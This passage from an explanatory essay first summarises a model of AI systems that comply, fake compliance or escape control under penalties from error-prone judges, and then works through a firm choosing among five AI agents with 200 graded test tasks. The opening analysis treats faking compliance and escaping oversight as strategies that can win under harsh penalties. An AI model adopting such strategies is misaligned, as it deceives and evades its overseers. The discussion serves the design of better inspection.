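$$1-(1-\epsilon)\pi, \qquad (1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi), \qquad 1-c_D, \qquad 1-c_E$$

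Lo and Zhao give an example with a 10% error rate, where compliance costs 10%, faking it 15% and escaping 20%:

| Penalty | Selfish | Compliant | Faking compliance | Escaping control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Systems that really comply grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, breaking the rules is worth the occasional penalty. The upper limit exists because judges sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake. A harsher penalty makes compliant systems lose more growth to those mistakes, while a system that fakes compliance loses the same amount as before. At a penalty of 90%, mistakes reduce compliant systems' growth by 9%, and systems that fake compliance grow faster.

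The formula suggests two ways to raise the limit. If judges made half as many mistakes, compliance would grow fastest at any penalty above 11%, even a total ban. Raising the cost of faking from 15% to just over 19% would also remove the upper limit. More accurate inspection helps reduce mistakes, and unannounced inspection helps raise the cost of faking, because an agent that doesn't know which jobs an expert will examine has to fake all of them. CARP's threshold similarly spares honest sellers from mistaken complaints.

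These percentages are illustrative, and Lo and Zhao assume that faking always works. The model still gives platforms a reason to improve their evidence before increasing penalties. Good behaviour may also fade when the penalties end. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, complying reduces a system's growth by 5% in each generation and brings no benefit once control ends. After 50 generations, the ratio of compliant to selfish systems has fallen to about 8% of its former value.

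### Choosing among five agents with 200 test tasks

Suppose a small firm has about 100 jobs a month for an AI agent and can afford to run and grade 200 test tasks. One of its five candidates, A, is a cheap general-purpose model. The firm first adjusts the agents' public results toward the average and asks the developers of the other four how many versions they tested. It uses this information to choose which agents to test, but not to pick a winner.

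For the test, the firm uses jobs its staff have already completed, so that a grader can compare each result with a good one. It also includes a few tasks that an agent should refuse. The firm removes the agents' names, shuffles the results and has the grader regrade the first ten at the end. Grading 200 results at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours.

Giving each agent 40 tasks would waste effort on the weakest. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) describes methods that spend more of a fixed budget on promising candidates. The firm uses a simple version, with 20 tasks for every agent and then 30 new ones for the best three:

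| Agent | Monthly price | First 20 tasks | Next 30 tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cheap default) | $20 | 15 | 22 | 37 of 50 |
| B | $100 | 17 | 25 | 42 of 50 |
| C | $250 | 16 | 26 | 42 of 50 |
| D | $100 | 12 | | |
| E | $60 | 11 | | |

Dropping D and E is fairly safe, since an agent that succeeds on 85% of such tasks would complete 12 or fewer out of 20 less than 1% of the time. The two rounds use 190 tasks, and the firm saves the last 10.

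B and C are tied, and C costs $150 more per month, so the firm prefers B unless the logs show that B skips important steps or that its stated confidence is much less accurate than C's. B succeeded on 8 tasks that A failed, and A succeeded on 3 that B failed, which puts B 10 points ahead of A with a margin of error of about 13 points. If gaps between such agents typically have a standard deviation of 7 points, shrinkage reduces the estimated lead to about 5 points. B would then complete five more jobs per month than A for an extra $80, or $16 per additional job, which is a good price if a failed job takes up an hour of staff time.

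The firm gives B 70% of its jobs, A 20% and newcomers 10%, starting the newcomers on jobs that can do little harm. Every month an expert inspects 10 finished jobs, chosen at random. When B's provider changes the underlying model, the firm tests B on the 10 saved tasks. If B's success rate is still 85%, it will succeed on 6 or fewer only 5% of the time. If the rate has dropped to 50%, that will happen 83% of the time. A drop to 75% would go unnoticed more than three quarters of the time.

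The firm still won't know whether B or C is better. If both succeed on around 85% of tasks and one is really 10 percentage points better, it would score higher in a test of 50 tasks each about 92% of the time. With a lead of 5 points, it would score higher about 75% of the time, and with 2 points, about 60%.

The test also can't rule out rare disasters. Fifty tasks without a disaster are consistent with a rate of almost 6%, and a rate of one in 1,000 would mean more than one disaster a year on average if B did all 100 jobs each month. Reading the logs may reveal a cause that the firm knows to look for, but not one that nobody has thought of. Other faults may appear only after months of use. The firm can't tell from 50 small jobs how B would behave with access to much more money, or after the inspections stop.
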